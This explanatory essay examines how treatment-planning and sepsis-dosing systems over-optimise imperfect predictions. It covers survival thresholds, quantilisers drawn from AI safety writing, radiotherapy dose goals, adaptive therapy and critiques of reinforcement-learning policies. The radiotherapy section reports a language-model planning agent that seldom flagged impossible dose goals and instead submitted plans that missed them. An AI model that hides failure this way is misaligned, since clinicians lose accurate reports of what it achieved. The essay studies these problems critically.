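A survival threshold can steer the search towards mild plans whose survival the model has overestimated, although it seems to answer the complaint that survival targets ignore the burden of treatment. Suppose true survival averages 60% across intensive plans and 55% across mild ones, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points within each group, and prediction errors have a standard deviation of 5 points. About one mild plan in 200 will have a predicted survival above a 70% threshold, but a search through 500 mild plans has a 92% chance of finding at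 least one. The system would then recommend a mild plan with a predicted survival of about 72% and a true survival of about 59%.

Feng, Shi and colleagues, in *Beyond Average Value Function in Precision Medicine*, make the threshold part of the objective. Their motivating case is a study of first-year medical interns, whose mood often dips. Each week, a policy decides whether to send an intern a text message. Feng and colleagues train it to maximise

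P(T₁ > α₁G₁, T₂ > α₂G₂, …, T_K > α_K G_K)

where G is the length of each stage (seven days), T is the time in good mood during that stage, and α is the required share. Setting α to 4/7 asks for at least four good days in every week. With a 90% chance of success each week, an intern would have only a 35% chance of ten good weeks in a row. Because such products become tiny over many stages, Feng and colleagues maximise the sum of their logarithms. They prove that this leads to the same best policy if each action has a fully predictable effect on the patient's next state. Otherwise, they are maximising a lower bound.

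As with one-year survival, time survived beyond the threshold does not affect the score. If one treatment gives every patient 14 months, while another gives 30% of patients five years and the rest six months, the first scores higher on a 12-month objective, by 100% to 30%, although average survival is 14 months on the first and about 22 months on the second.

### Passing by luck

Suppose that every plan would truly give a patient a 60% chance of surviving the year. The model's errors are independent, with a standard deviation of 5 points, and the threshold is 70%. A plan passes only if its error is at least two standard deviations above zero, which happens 2.3% of the time. The chance that at least one of n plans passes is

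1 − (1 − 0.023)ⁿ

This comes to 37% for 20 plans and 90% for 100. The physician would then see a plan with a predicted survival of about 72%, although it is no better than the plans the system rejected.

When plans differ in true survival, passing the threshold is some evidence that a plan is better. If true survival has a standard deviation of 3 points across plans, as in the earlier example of the optimizer's curse, about one plan in 23 passes. The plans that pass have an average predicted survival of 72% but an average true survival of 63%. A physician who asked for 70% would therefore usually get a plan whose true survival is well below that.

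Applying the threshold to a corrected prediction would avoid this. In the example, the correction keeps only 26.5% of each plan's lead over the average, so the original prediction would have to be about 98% for the corrected one to reach 70%. Almost no plan would pass, and the physician would learn that the target is unrealistic for this patient.

### Whether a threshold prevents over-optimisation

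The next table shows the effect of the physician raising the threshold. The last column includes the rare large errors from the earlier example, in which one plan in 50 is an unusual combination with a predicted survival of 85% and a true survival of 40%. The second and third columns exclude these plans.

| Threshold | Plans tried, on average | Predicted survival of the accepted plan | True survival, ordinary errors only | True survival, with rare large errors |
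|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 65% | 61% | 60% |
| 65% | 5 | 68% | 62% | 60% |
| 70% | 23 | 72% | 63% | 56% |
| 75% | 198 | 77% | 64% | 45% |

A modest threshold protects the patient. If the system scored 100 plans and kept the highest, the rare errors would lower true survival to 43%, whereas stopping at the first plan predicted to reach 65% keeps it at 60%. But a threshold of 75% removes nearly all of that protection, because few ordinary plans can pass it and about 80% of the plans that do are the harmful combinations.

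Low thresholds also have a drawback. With ordinary errors only, a threshold of 60% lowers true survival by about three points compared with the best of 100 plans. Radiotherapy shows how accepting a "good enough" plan can mean missing a better one. *Towards Human-Centric Intelligent Treatment Planning for Radiation Therapy* cites an analysis of the RTOG-0126 trial, in which 9.1% of patients received plans with a 10% higher risk of complications in healthy tissue. Better planning could have avoided this extra risk.

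Feeding scores back to the proposer makes a demanding threshold easier to reach, but reaching it is no better a sign of true survival. In the earlier feedback example, the highest predicted survival averaged 75% after only 40 plans, but true survival on the plan with that prediction was still about 64%.

### Choosing at random among acceptable plans

A system could also pick at random from the plans that score well. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, presents Jessica Taylor's version of this idea, the quantiliser. It starts from a base distribution of options, such as the treatments doctors ordinarily choose, ranks them by the proxy, and draws one at random from the top fraction q. No option's probability can rise by more than a factor of 1/q. If 2% of ordinary plans are dangerous and q is 10%, the chance of choosing a dangerous plan is at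 most 20%, however badly the model overrates them.

In the example with rare large errors, true survival is about 60% when the plan is drawn at random from the top quarter and 58% when it is drawn from the top tenth, compared with 43% for the plan with the highest predicted survival out of 100. But drawing from the top tenth is slightly worse than drawing from the whole distribution, so a quantiliser limits the damage without guaranteeing a gain. *Embedded Agency* warns that lowering the fraction seems to improve performance while the risk grows, until the system fails, possibly suddenly.

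A loop that stops at the first passing plan is a quantiliser if the proposer draws plans independently from a fixed distribution, because the plan it returns is then a random draw from all the plans that would pass. In the example with ordinary errors, a 70% threshold selects from the top 4% of plans, so any plan is at most about 23 times as likely to be chosen as it is to be proposed. A standard quantiliser uses the same fraction for every patient, but under a fixed survival threshold the fraction shrinks for the sickest patients, which makes the selection stronger for them. The loop also stops being a quantiliser if the proposer learns from the scores, because its proposals then shift towards plans the model overrates.

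*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) argues that limiting optimisation in general restricts all of a system's planning, and that the benefit is unlikely to justify the lost performance. For treatment plans, the loss depends on the predictor. With the ordinary errors above, choosing at random among the plans that pass the 70% threshold lowers true survival by less than one point compared with taking the best of 100. If true survival varied between plans by 10 points instead of 3, drawing from the top tenth would give 76% survival, while taking the best of 100 would give 82%.

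*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that suitably weak optimisation of an imperfect proxy can improve on current performance even where a highly capable optimiser would cause a catastrophe. The proof establishes only that a suitable proxy and a safe level of optimisation exist, so a physician choosing a survival threshold would still have to find that level.

### The same figure for different patients

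Whether a 70% threshold is modest or demanding depends on the patient. The table applies it to four patients whose plans differ in average true survival, and includes only ordinary errors.

| Average true survival across her plans | Plans tried before one passes | Predicted survival of that plan | True survival on that plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1.2 | 77% | 76% |
| 65% | 5 | 73% | 67% |
| 60% | 23 | 72% | 63% |
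| 50% | 3,300 | 71% | 56% |

For the healthiest patient, the search usually stops at the first plan without looking for a better one. For the sickest patient, it runs until it finds a plan with an extreme prediction error, and the physician sees a forecast that is 16 points too high. Limiting the number of rounds is safer for the sickest patient because the search would usually end before any plan met the threshold.

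Physicians also differ in what they accept. *Towards Human-Centric Intelligent Treatment Planning for Radiation Therapy* notes that personal preference may lead a physician to reject a radiotherapy plan that meets standard guidelines. If one physician enters 65% and another enters 75% for the same patient, the second physician's search will be about 40 times as long. If the model's errors are rare but large, the second physician would on average get a much worse plan.

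If the physician changes the threshold after seeing the results, a pass loses most of its information. Suppose again that the patient's true chance of survival is 60% under every plan, and that the system scores 20 plans. With a threshold of 70%, at least one plan passes by luck 37% of the time. If the physician sees a best score of 68% and lowers the threshold to match, a pass is certain. Even a threshold fixed at 68% in advance would let at least one plan through 68% of the time, and one fixed at 65% would do so 97% of the time. Raising the threshold because the first plan was easy to find makes a pass harder to get, but it also makes the forecast less accurate. Moving from 65% to 70% increases the average overstatement from 6 points to 9. Unless the system logs these changes, a colleague who reads "threshold met" cannot tell whether the physician set the threshold before or after seeing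 the plan.

### Deriving a threshold from benefits and harms

Medicine has a well-established method for setting thresholds of the trigger kind. Pauker and Kassirer showed in 1975 that the right cut-off for treating a patient who may have a disease follows from two quantities. B is the net benefit of treatment if she has the disease, and H is the net harm if she does not. A doctor should treat when the probability of disease is above

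p* = H / (H + B)

Consider a patient whose scan, months after brain surgery, shows a shadow that could be a returning tumour or harmless scarring. In quality-adjusted months of life, invented for the example, her prospects are:

| | Treat now | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Tumour has returned | 10 | 6 |
| Harmless scarring | 19 | 20 |

Here B is 4 and H is 1, so p* is 1/5, or 20%. If the chance of a tumour is 30%, treating gives 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 19 = 16.3 months and waiting gives 15.8. At 10%, waiting is better, giving 18.6 months compared with 18.1 for treating. If treatment did twice as much harm to a patient without a tumour, H would be 2 and the cut-off would rise to 33%.

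Their later paper, *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), adds the option of a further test, which creates two cut-offs. Suppose a biopsy detects 90% of returning tumours, gives a false alarm for 10% of scars and loses the patient 0.05 quality-adjusted months. By the same calculation, the doctor should wait if the chance of a tumour is below 4%, treat without a biopsy if it is above 65%, and order the biopsy in between.

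The values in such a table belong to the people making the choice. Sinclair, Cook and colleagues express them as the largest number of patients one would treat to prevent a single bad event. Treatment is then worthwhile if the risk without it is above

1 / (that number × the share of events that treatment prevents)

If a drug prevents a quarter of deaths, and a patient and doctor would accept treating 20 people to prevent one death, they should use the drug when the patient's risk of death is above 1/(20 × 0.25), or 20%.

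The same reasoning suggests that a planning loop's threshold should be how much survival one plan adds over the alternative, rather than a fixed survival figure. If a patient would accept an intensive treatment only for five extra percentage points of one-year survival, the intensive plan has to reach 71% when the milder plan offers 66%, but only 45% when the milder plan offers 40%.

### Checking a threshold against data

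Decision-curve analysis tests whether a prediction model is useful at a given cut-off. It scores a model by its net benefit:

net benefit = true positives/n − false positives/n × p*/(1 − p*)

The final factor converts false alarms into the same units as correct treatments. At a cut-off of 20% it is 0.25, so four unnecessary treatments cancel out one necessary one. Suppose 200 of 1,000 patients have a returning tumour, and doctors who follow the model treat 300 people, 150 of whom have one. The net benefit is 0.15 − 0.15 × 0.25, or about 0.11. Treating everyone scores 0.2 − 0.8 × 0.25 = 0, the same as treating no one, so the model helps at this cut-off. Repeating the calculation at other cut-offs produces the curve. *decisionpanel threshold calculator*, the documentation for a software tool, advises users to work out p* from their own estimates of harm and benefit and then read the curve at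 that point. If they instead chose the cut-off that makes the model look best, the result would not reflect those estimates.

Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event*, examine what happens when the predictions feeding such a rule may be wrong. They measure regret, the welfare lost compared with a doctor who knows the true probability:

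regret = chance of choosing the wrong treatment × loss from that mistake

Maximum regret is the largest regret possible across all the situations that might be true. A prediction error, large or small, causes regret only when it puts the estimate on the wrong side of the cut-off.

They mainly criticise using one cut-off for everybody. In an example with two equally common groups of patients, welfare runs from 0 (untreated disease) to 1 (no disease and no treatment). Treatment removes any disease in both groups, but leaves the first with a welfare of 0.9 and the second, who suffer severe side effects, with 0.1. The right cut-off is 10% for the first group and 90% for the second. With a shared cut-off of 50%, maximum regret is 0.4 even if every prediction is perfect. A doctor with no predictions who treated everyone in the first group and no one in the second would have a maximum regret of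 0.1.

Dominitz and Manski computed a similar result for four groups. A shared cut-off gave a maximum regret of at least 0.28 with perfect predictions and about 0.4 with three common but oversimplified models, compared with 0.20 for using no data. Giving each group its own cut-off reduced these figures to zero for perfect predictions and to between 0.20 and 0.23 for the three models. These worst cases depend on what the doctor can rule out. When Dominitz and Manski assumed that risk never falls from one group to the next, perfect predictions with a shared cut-off had a maximum regret of 0.15, which is better than using no data.

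They also show that the textbook cut-off may no longer be the best one when the model is wrong. In one of their settings the correct cut-off was 50%, but a simple linear model did better with 30% or 70%. This complicates a system in which developers build the predictor and a physician later sets the threshold, because the best threshold depends on the model's errors, and the physician may know little about them.

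Clinical guidelines often use a single threshold. American guidance recommends considering preventive treatment for breast cancer when a woman's predicted five-year risk is above 1.7%, and surveillance below that. Dominitz and Manski found no explanation for this threshold in the documentation and think it curious that it does not vary with age or other illnesses. By contrast, guidance on bowel-cancer screening becomes more restrictive for older patients.

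Pauker and Kassirer's rule, decision curves and this regret analysis only partly apply to a planner that compares survival under different treatments. Dominitz and Manski assume that treatment does not affect whether the disease is present, so there is one probability to estimate for each patient. But in a planning loop, the probability of survival changes with every plan.

### Dose goals in radiotherapy

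Radiotherapy planners already revise plans repeatedly against clinicians' thresholds. In *OpenGray*, Nusrat and Thind (2026) examined 39 planning runs by SAGE, a language-model agent that plans radiosurgery for brain tumours. Each run had five goals. At least 95% of the target had to receive 21 gray, and the other four goals limited the peak dose in the target, the dose to the brainstem, the dose to the optic chiasm, and the volume of normal brain receiving 12 gray. The agent adjusts the priorities of the planning objectives, commercial software calculates the resulting dose, and the run ends when all five goals are met or after ten attempts.

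One patient's run took four dose calculations:

| Attempt | Target receiving 21 gray | Peak dose in the target | Normal brain receiving 12 gray |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.75% | 22.2 gray | 3.3 cm³ |
| 2 | 60.71% | 23.0 gray | 3.4 cm³ |
| 3 | 87.97% | 23.6 gray | 3.3 cm³ |
| 4 | 96.62% | 25.7 gray | 3.8 cm³ |

Planning stopped at the fourth attempt. The peak dose had risen towards its limit of 26.5 gray, while the normal brain volume stayed well below its limit of 10 cm³. In all, 35 of the 39 runs met every goal, 28 of them after a single calculation.

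In the other four runs, one goal failed at every attempt. The agent correctly named the failing goals in all 88 of its replies across the 39 runs, but its instructions included no way to stop and ask for help. In one of the four, it did have instructions to flag the goal as infeasible if it still failed after four attempts. It never flagged the goal, probably because it saw only its last three attempts and nobody had told it the attempt number.

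To test whether agents recognise impossible goals, Nusrat and Thind built planning tasks with known answers. In some, the tumour target overlapped the jawbone and the two had conflicting dose goals. For one patient, 631 voxels (small blocks of tissue) lay in both. The goals allowed at most 286 to receive too little dose for the target and 3 to receive too much for the jaw, so no plan could satisfy both. An agent using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra for every planning step reported only 25% of these contradictions. Otherwise, it used up its attempts and submitted a plan that missed its goals. A short script that did the arithmetic caught nine out of ten. Even on tasks with a known solution, 24% of the plans from the two systems using this model missed a goal that the solution had met.

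As with a dose goal, software would need a way to report that it cannot meet a survival threshold, but it would have less evidence for that report. Software can sometimes prove that a dose goal is impossible, but nobody can prove from a scan that a 70% chance of survival is unachievable. Plans also rarely pass a dose goal by luck, because dose calculations have small errors. If the survival predictions in the earlier example had errors of half a point instead of five, plans that passed the 70% threshold would have a true survival of 70.5%. Meeting a dose goal still does not show that the dose was right. In RTOG 0617, patients given 74 gray died sooner than those given a lower dose.

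Even calculated doses carry some uncertainty, because patients lie in a slightly different position each day. In *Percentile-based probabilistic optimization*, de Jong, Breedveld and colleagues (2026) build this uncertainty into the threshold for proton therapy. At every step of the optimisation, their method simulates 1,000 complete courses of treatment with random errors in position and in how far the protons travel. A goal might require nearly all of the tumour to receive at least 66.5 gray in 90% of those courses. The method ranks the courses for each goal, sets aside the worst 10% and improves the plan for the rest.

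De Jong and colleagues tried it on twelve patients with head and neck cancer. In the eight with tumours of the middle throat, the dose reached in 90% of courses had a median of 66.6 gray, very close to the goal. In seven of these eight, doses to healthy organs were lower than with a standard method tuned to the same tumour coverage, though the median reduction for the jaw was only 0.7 gray. In the other four patients, who had tumours behind the nose, the changes in tumour coverage were small and inconsistent.

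A survival planner could use a similar rule and require a 90% chance that a plan's true survival is above 70%. Before any correction for selection, a familiar plan with an error of 2 points would need a predicted survival of about 73%, while an unusual one with an error of 8 points would need about 80%. The rule would therefore favour well-understood plans, but if every plan had the same error, it would only raise the threshold and lengthen the search. De Jong and colleagues can also draw on measurements of how far patients move, whereas developers have no comparable measurements of a survival model's errors on treatments that doctors have rarely given.

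### The 50% rule in adaptive therapy

Adaptive cancer therapy uses thresholds to decide when to pause and restart a drug. Continuous treatment kills the cells that respond to it and leaves resistant cells free to grow. Pausing treatment keeps some responsive cells alive to compete with the resistant ones. The usual rule compares the current tumour burden, N, with the burden at the start, N₀:

drug on until N < 0.5 × N₀, then off until N ≥ N₀

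In *Mathematical Model-Driven Deep Learning Enables Personalized Adaptive Therapy*, Gallagher, Strobl and colleagues summarise a pilot trial of this rule in 17 men with advanced prostate cancer. Doctors followed the tumours with scans and monthly blood tests. Median time without progression was 19.2 months longer than in a matched group of earlier patients on continuous treatment, and the men received 46% less of the drug. The trial was not randomised, and only four of the 17 achieved long-term control.

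The 50% figure is a rule of thumb, and Gallagher (2024), in *Learning to Adapt*, asks whether any single threshold can suit all patients. In a simulated patient, the tumour progressed after 450 days on continuous treatment and 662 days under the 50% rule. A policy trained by reinforcement learning delayed progression to an average of 745 days. Gallagher and colleagues found that this policy was close to a simple threshold rule, treating when the tumour was above a certain size, such as 83% of its original size, and pausing when it was below. Across simulations fitted to real patients, the best thresholds ranged from 73% to 100%.

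These thresholds also depended on how often doctors could check the tumour, because a tumour allowed to stay large may grow past the limit between visits. A policy trained on one simulated patient did worse than the 50% rule on some faster-growing tumours. Gallagher and colleagues therefore propose treating each patient for one cycle under the standard rule and fitting the simulation to the response before setting a personal threshold. A survival planner has no such trial cycle, because doctors cannot see whether a patient survives the year and then revise that year's plan.

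Results from other simulations differ on how far the rule can be taken. *Ensemble optimal control for managing drug resistance in cancer therapies* (2025) delays the first treatment until the tumour has grown by almost 20%, the point at which growth would count as progression. In one simulated case, this postponed progression from day 424 to day 459. According to the paper, its threshold is not a clinical recommendation, and patients with large tumours may need early treatment. *Conditional Success of Adaptive Therapy* (2025) reports that pausing treatment works for some simulated tumours only within a certain range of thresholds, and that continuous treatment is better for others at any threshold.

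## What reinforcement learning for septic shock has shown

In septic shock, an infection lowers blood pressure so much that organs begin to fail. Doctors give intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that narrow the blood vessels) and adjust the doses from hour to hour, with little agreement on the best dose of each. Intensive-care units record the doses, the patient's measurements and whether the patient lived. Researchers used these records to train computers to choose sepsis treatments years before anyone built a cancer planner around a language model, so critics have had time to examine the results closely.

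### Learning doses from old records

A typical system divides each patient's stay into one-hour steps, with one state per step. Researchers limit the number of possible actions by sorting fluid doses into five bins, from no dose to the highest quarter of doses, and doing the same for vasopressors, which gives 25 combinations. In the simplest version, the only reward comes at the end and is +100 for survival or −100 for death.

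Q-learning, a standard method, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total future reward from taking action a in state s and then choosing the best-looking action at every later step. It works through the records and adjusts the estimate after each step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward at this step, s′ is the state an hour later, and the maximum is taken over the actions a′ available in that state. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count slightly less, and α sets the size of the adjustment. Suppose the estimate for a dose is 40 and the best estimate in the next state is 60. With no reward yet, γ = 0.99 and α = 0.1, the new estimate is 40 + 0.1 × (0.99 × 60 − 40), or about 41.9. Over many passes, these updates carry the final reward of +100 or −100 back to the estimates for earlier decisions. The finished policy takes the action with the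 highest Q in each state.

Taking the maximum of the estimates is unreliable when doctors have rarely tried some of the doses. Suppose 70% of patients in a certain state survive whatever dose they get. The records contain 1,000 patients for each common dose, so those estimates are close to 70%. Ten other doses went to only five patients each. The chance that all five patients on a given rare dose survived is 0.7⁵, or 17%, and the chance that this happened with at least one of the ten doses is 84%. The maximum is then an estimate of 100% survival for a dose that is no better than the others.

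This is the optimizer's curse again, but Q-learning also spreads the error. On the ±100 scale, the state's true value is 40 and its inflated value is 100. Any treatment that leads to this state gets a target of 99 instead of 39.6, so luck among five patients can change the recommendations for patients still hours away from it. A system that learned by trial and error would give the overrated dose, and its estimate would fall as some patients died, but a system trained only on old records gets no such correction. Conservative learning methods aim to limit this error by lowering the estimated value of actions with little data.

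### The AI Clinician

The best-known sepsis policy is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski, Celi and colleagues presented in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018). They developed it on 17,083 intensive-care admissions at a Boston teaching hospital and tested it on 79,073 admissions elsewhere in the United States. For each four-hour step, a clustering algorithm used 48 recorded variables to assign the patient to one of 750 states. The actions were the 25 dose combinations described above. The reward depended on survival to 90 days in the Boston data and on survival to hospital discharge in the test data, which did not include 90-day survival.

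Komorowski and colleagues found the policy with policy iteration rather than Q-learning. They first counted how often each dose had led from one state to another. Policy iteration then alternates between calculating the value of a policy and switching each state to its highest-value action, so it takes a maximum, as Q-learning does. To guard against rare doses, they excluded transitions that appeared fewer than five times in the training records.

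A minimum of five is low, as the example above shows. The 13,666 training patients had roughly 14 steps each, an average of about ten records for each combination of state and dose, but the records were spread very unevenly.

The policy favoured less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors had given. In the test data, doctors gave vasopressors 17% of the time, and the policy would have given them 30% of the time. The policy's estimated value on the same data was 84.5 on the ±100 scale, compared with 56.9 for the doctors. Komorowski and colleagues concluded that the value of its treatments was "on average reliably higher than human clinicians".

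They also reported that mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to the recommended ones, and rose as doses moved further above or below the recommendation. Confounding by indication could produce much of this pattern even if the policy were useless. For example, a policy that always recommended low doses would best match the treatment of the mildest cases. The main claim therefore depends on the estimated values of 84.5 and 56.9.

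### When one patient carries most of the weight

Those values come from off-policy evaluation, which uses records of patients treated under one policy to estimate how another would perform. The usual tool is importance sampling. It gives more weight to patients whose doctors happened to do what the new policy recommends, especially if doctors seldom did so. A patient's weight is a product over all the steps:

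weight = product of (new policy's probability of the dose given ÷ doctors' probability of that dose)

Suppose ten patients each had two dosing decisions, and the new policy always recommends the same dose. Doctors gave that dose both times to patients A to D and at most once to the other six.

| Patient | Doctors' probability of the two doses | Weight | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 × 0.2 | 50 | Lived |
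| B | 0.5 × 0.4 | 5 | Died |
| C | 0.5 × 0.5 | 4 | Died |
| D | 0.8 × 0.5 | 2.5 | Lived |
| E to J | Any | 0 | Five of six lived |

Plain importance sampling adds up the survivors' weights and divides by the number of patients. Here that gives 52.5/10, or a survival rate of 525%. The method is unbiased, so errors like this would average out over many datasets, but *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) warns of high variance when the two policies have little in common. Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead, which keeps the estimate between 0% and 100% but introduces some bias. Here it gives 52.5/61.5, or 85%.

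The new policy's estimated survival rate is 15 percentage points higher than the 70% the doctors achieved, but patient A has 81% of the weight in that estimate. If A had died, the estimate would have been 4%.

Effective sample size measures this problem. It is roughly the number of equally weighted patients who would give an equally precise estimate:

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² ÷ sum of squared weights

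For the ten patients, this is 61.5² ÷ 2,547, or about 1.5. If all ten had the same weight, it would be 10.

Long treatments make the problem worse because every extra step multiplies the weights again. In the AI Clinician's test data, patients received close to the recommended amount of fluid about 36% of the time. At that rate, only one patient in 1.6 million would match for 14 steps in a row if matches at different steps were independent. They are not independent, because a patient who needs no drugs may match at every step, so the patients who keep their statistical weight probably include many who were never very ill.

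Komorowski and colleagues softened the policy for the evaluation, so that it took the recommended action 99% of the time and split the remaining 1% among the 24 other actions. This keeps every patient's weight above zero but makes little practical difference, because a single mismatched dose still cuts a patient's weight by a factor of about 2,400 compared with an equally common dose that matches.

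Months before the AI Clinician paper appeared, Gottesman and colleagues published *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018). They tried four modern versions of importance sampling on sepsis records and judged all of them unreliable for evaluating sepsis treatment, including two that also used a model of patients' outcomes. Komorowski and colleagues knew of these difficulties, and they thank Gottesman in their paper for help with the methodology.

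### The dispute over the AI Clinician

Jeter and colleagues criticised the AI Clinician in 2019, in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, after looking closely at the treatment it would suggest for individual patients. The developers replied within weeks, in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019). According to their reply, the critics trained their own model on 5,366 patients from the Boston database, all of whom had received both fluids and vasopressors. The critics highlighted a result in which a policy of giving no drugs usually scored higher than the doctors, and they suspected that the AI Clinician's high score had the same cause. They also showed one patient's blood pressure over time beside the doses that their model suggested.

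Komorowski and colleagues objected that a different model trained on a small, selected group could not show whether their results were reproducible. They called the single patient cherry-picked and pointed out that doctors had tolerated that patient's very low blood pressure for more than ten hours, which suggests unusual circumstances. They replied that weighted importance sampling scores the no-drug policy only on patients who received no drugs, who are the healthiest. They argued that the AI Clinician could not be benefiting in the same way because it recommends more vasopressor than doctors give.

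That answer is a substantial concession, because if the method can rate withholding all treatment above normal care, a high score is weak evidence for any policy. The point about vasopressors is partly convincing, since a bias towards untreated patients should lower the recommended doses. But the AI Clinician did recommend less fluid, which is consistent with that bias.

Two further checks in the reply also offer limited reassurance. Doctors had taken the recommended action more than 5% of the time in 513 of the 750 states, leaving 237 where it was rarer. When Komorowski and colleagues simulated patients with their model, 22.47% died, compared with 22.5% of real patients. However, the simulated patients received the doctors' usual treatment, so the match provides little evidence about the treatments the AI Clinician would change.

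The reported values suggest that survivors dominated the policy's score. Records ran for up to 72 hours, or 18 steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, a survivor with a full record scores 100 × 0.99¹⁷, or 84.3, and one with 14 steps scores 87.8. For records of this length, the doctors' value of 56.9 corresponds to a survival rate of 82% to 84%, close to the 83.6% of test patients who left hospital alive. The AI Clinician's value of 84.5 corresponds to a survival rate of 98% to 100%. Better dosing of two treatments is very unlikely to prevent nearly all deaths from sepsis, so the estimate more plausibly rests on too few patients.

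Komorowski and colleagues built 500 versions of the model and kept the one with the best lower confidence limit, which would normally inflate its score. Testing the chosen version on data from separate hospitals removes that inflation but not the problems with weights and confounding. In their reply, they accepted that off-policy evaluation is very difficult and that the system was far from ready to direct treatment.

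### OVISS: when to start vasopressin

Norepinephrine is the standard first vasopressor, and doctors may add a second drug, vasopressin, if blood pressure stays too low. A later study, *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS; Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, JAMA, 2025), used reinforcement learning to address the narrower question of when to add vasopressin.

The only decision in each hour was whether to start vasopressin, so OVISS avoided the 25 dose combinations. The researchers trained the rule on 3,608 patients from five California hospitals and validated it on 628 others from the same hospitals and 10,217 patients from 227 hospitals elsewhere. For the external patients, the rule and the doctors compared as follows:

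| | Doctors | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| Patients started on vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Median time after shock began | 5 hours | 4 hours |
| Median norepinephrine dose at the start (micrograms per kg per minute) | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Median organ-failure score at the start (0 to 24) | 9 | 7 |
| Median blood lactate at the start (mmol/L) | 3.6 | 2.5 |

The rule would therefore nearly triple vasopressin use and give the drug to patients who were less ill. When the doctors' action matched the rule, the odds of death in hospital were 19% lower after adjustment (odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91). The odds of needing kidney replacement therapy were 53% lower, and the odds of needing a ventilator did not differ. Of the 2,362 patients for whom the rule recommended vasopressin and who received it, only 14% started it in the recommended hour.

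Kalimouttou and colleagues also used weighted importance sampling. They estimated the rule's advantage in average reward at 31 points (interval 15 to 52) in the validation data. Among the 628 California patients alone, the estimate was 15 points (−48 to 129). The method can be this imprecise with several hundred patients.

They checked for confounding in several ways. One was the E-value, the strength that an unrecorded factor would need in order to explain the result completely. When deaths are common, the square root of the odds ratio approximates the relative risk. Here √0.81 is 0.9, which is 1.11 when inverted, and the standard formula gives

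E = 1.11 + √(1.11 × 0.11) = 1.46

A factor that made both agreement with the rule and survival 1.46 times as likely could therefore account for the whole association. One that made both about 1.27 times as likely could bring the confidence interval to include no effect. Prompt antibiotics, control of the source of infection and a more attentive team could each be such a factor, and the data do not record them. Kalimouttou and colleagues mention that earlier vasopressin may be a sign of closer monitoring.

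Another check added characteristics of the hospital and the intensive-care unit. The odds ratio in the Pittsburgh hospitals, which supplied most of the external patients, was then 0.87 (interval 0.75 to 1.01).

The study also included two falsification tests, which check for effects that should not exist. In the first, agreement with the rule did not predict whether patients died in an odd-numbered or an even-numbered hour. This test could expose an error in the timing of the data, but not confounding by better antibiotic treatment, which would reduce deaths in odd and even hours alike. In the second, a policy of starting vasopressin in every patient two hours after shock began showed no association with mortality (odds ratio 1.10, 0.94 to 1.30). If the rule works, its benefit therefore has to come from choosing the right patients and moments.

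The mortality result was no longer statistically significant when the researchers lowered the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.95 (odds ratio 0.91, 0.79 to 1.11), used two-hour steps, or weighted every part of the reward equally.

### A reward that vasopressin can earn directly

The OVISS reward combined death in hospital with hourly changes in blood lactate, blood pressure, organ-failure score and norepinephrine dose. Vasopressin raises blood pressure, so doctors can give less norepinephrine. The organ-failure score also includes norepinephrine dose. Three of the five parts of the reward can therefore improve because vasopressin has replaced some of the norepinephrine, even if the patient is no closer to recovery.

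Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC'S of AI*, give the reward's penalty for death as 20 points and its bonus for a reduction in norepinephrine as 1 point, and warn that repeated small bonuses can outweigh a death. On those two figures, one extra hour with a falling dose is worth as much as a five-percentage-point cut in the risk of death. If vasopressin produced four such hours, it would score higher even if it raised mortality by 15 percentage points.

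Discounting favours short-term rewards over survival even more. With hourly steps and a factor of 0.99, a death four days later carries only 38% of the full penalty, while bonuses for reducing norepinephrine may arrive within hours.

The reward favours vasopressin by construction, but it is harder to establish whether this changed the final rule. The odds ratio of 0.81 is based on deaths and does not depend on how the reward counts norepinephrine, which is evidence that the rule captured more than a drug substitution. The equal-weights analysis does not settle the question because it made death a smaller part of the reward. As Murray and colleagues point out, the informative test would make death outweigh any possible sum of bonuses. The loss of significance under equal weights does show that the favourable result depended on the weighting, and it is consistent with the suspicion that a reward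 dominated by norepinephrine and blood pressure produces a rule with little connection to survival.

Lower norepinephrine doses may be valuable in themselves, because high doses can disturb the heart's rhythm. But Komorowski and colleagues, who developed the AI Clinician, deliberately left such measures out of its reward. In their 2019 reply, they cited trials in which improving blood pressure, urine output or oxygen levels in the short term led to worse survival.

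### What randomised trials say about vasopressin

The results of VASST, the main trial of vasopressin, were published in 2008. The double-blind trial compared low-dose vasopressin with norepinephrine in 778 adults with septic shock, as NEJM Clinician reports. All were already receiving vasopressors, and Critical Care Reviews lists 27 centres in Canada, Australia and the United States. Vasopressin did not significantly reduce deaths by day 28 or day 90, according to Omnicuris' *Vasopressin can reduce catecholamine exposure*.

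Patients with less severe shock seemed to do better on vasopressin, and Kalimouttou and colleagues see this as support for their rule. The trial separated less severe from more severe shock at a norepinephrine dose of 15 micrograms a minute, or about 0.19 micrograms per kilogram a minute for someone weighing 80 kg, which is close to the dose at which the rule typically starts vasopressin. But the difference between the two groups could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.10). The trial also does not rule out a benefit from early treatment, because patients waited an average of 11.9 hours between meeting the entry criteria and receiving the study drug.

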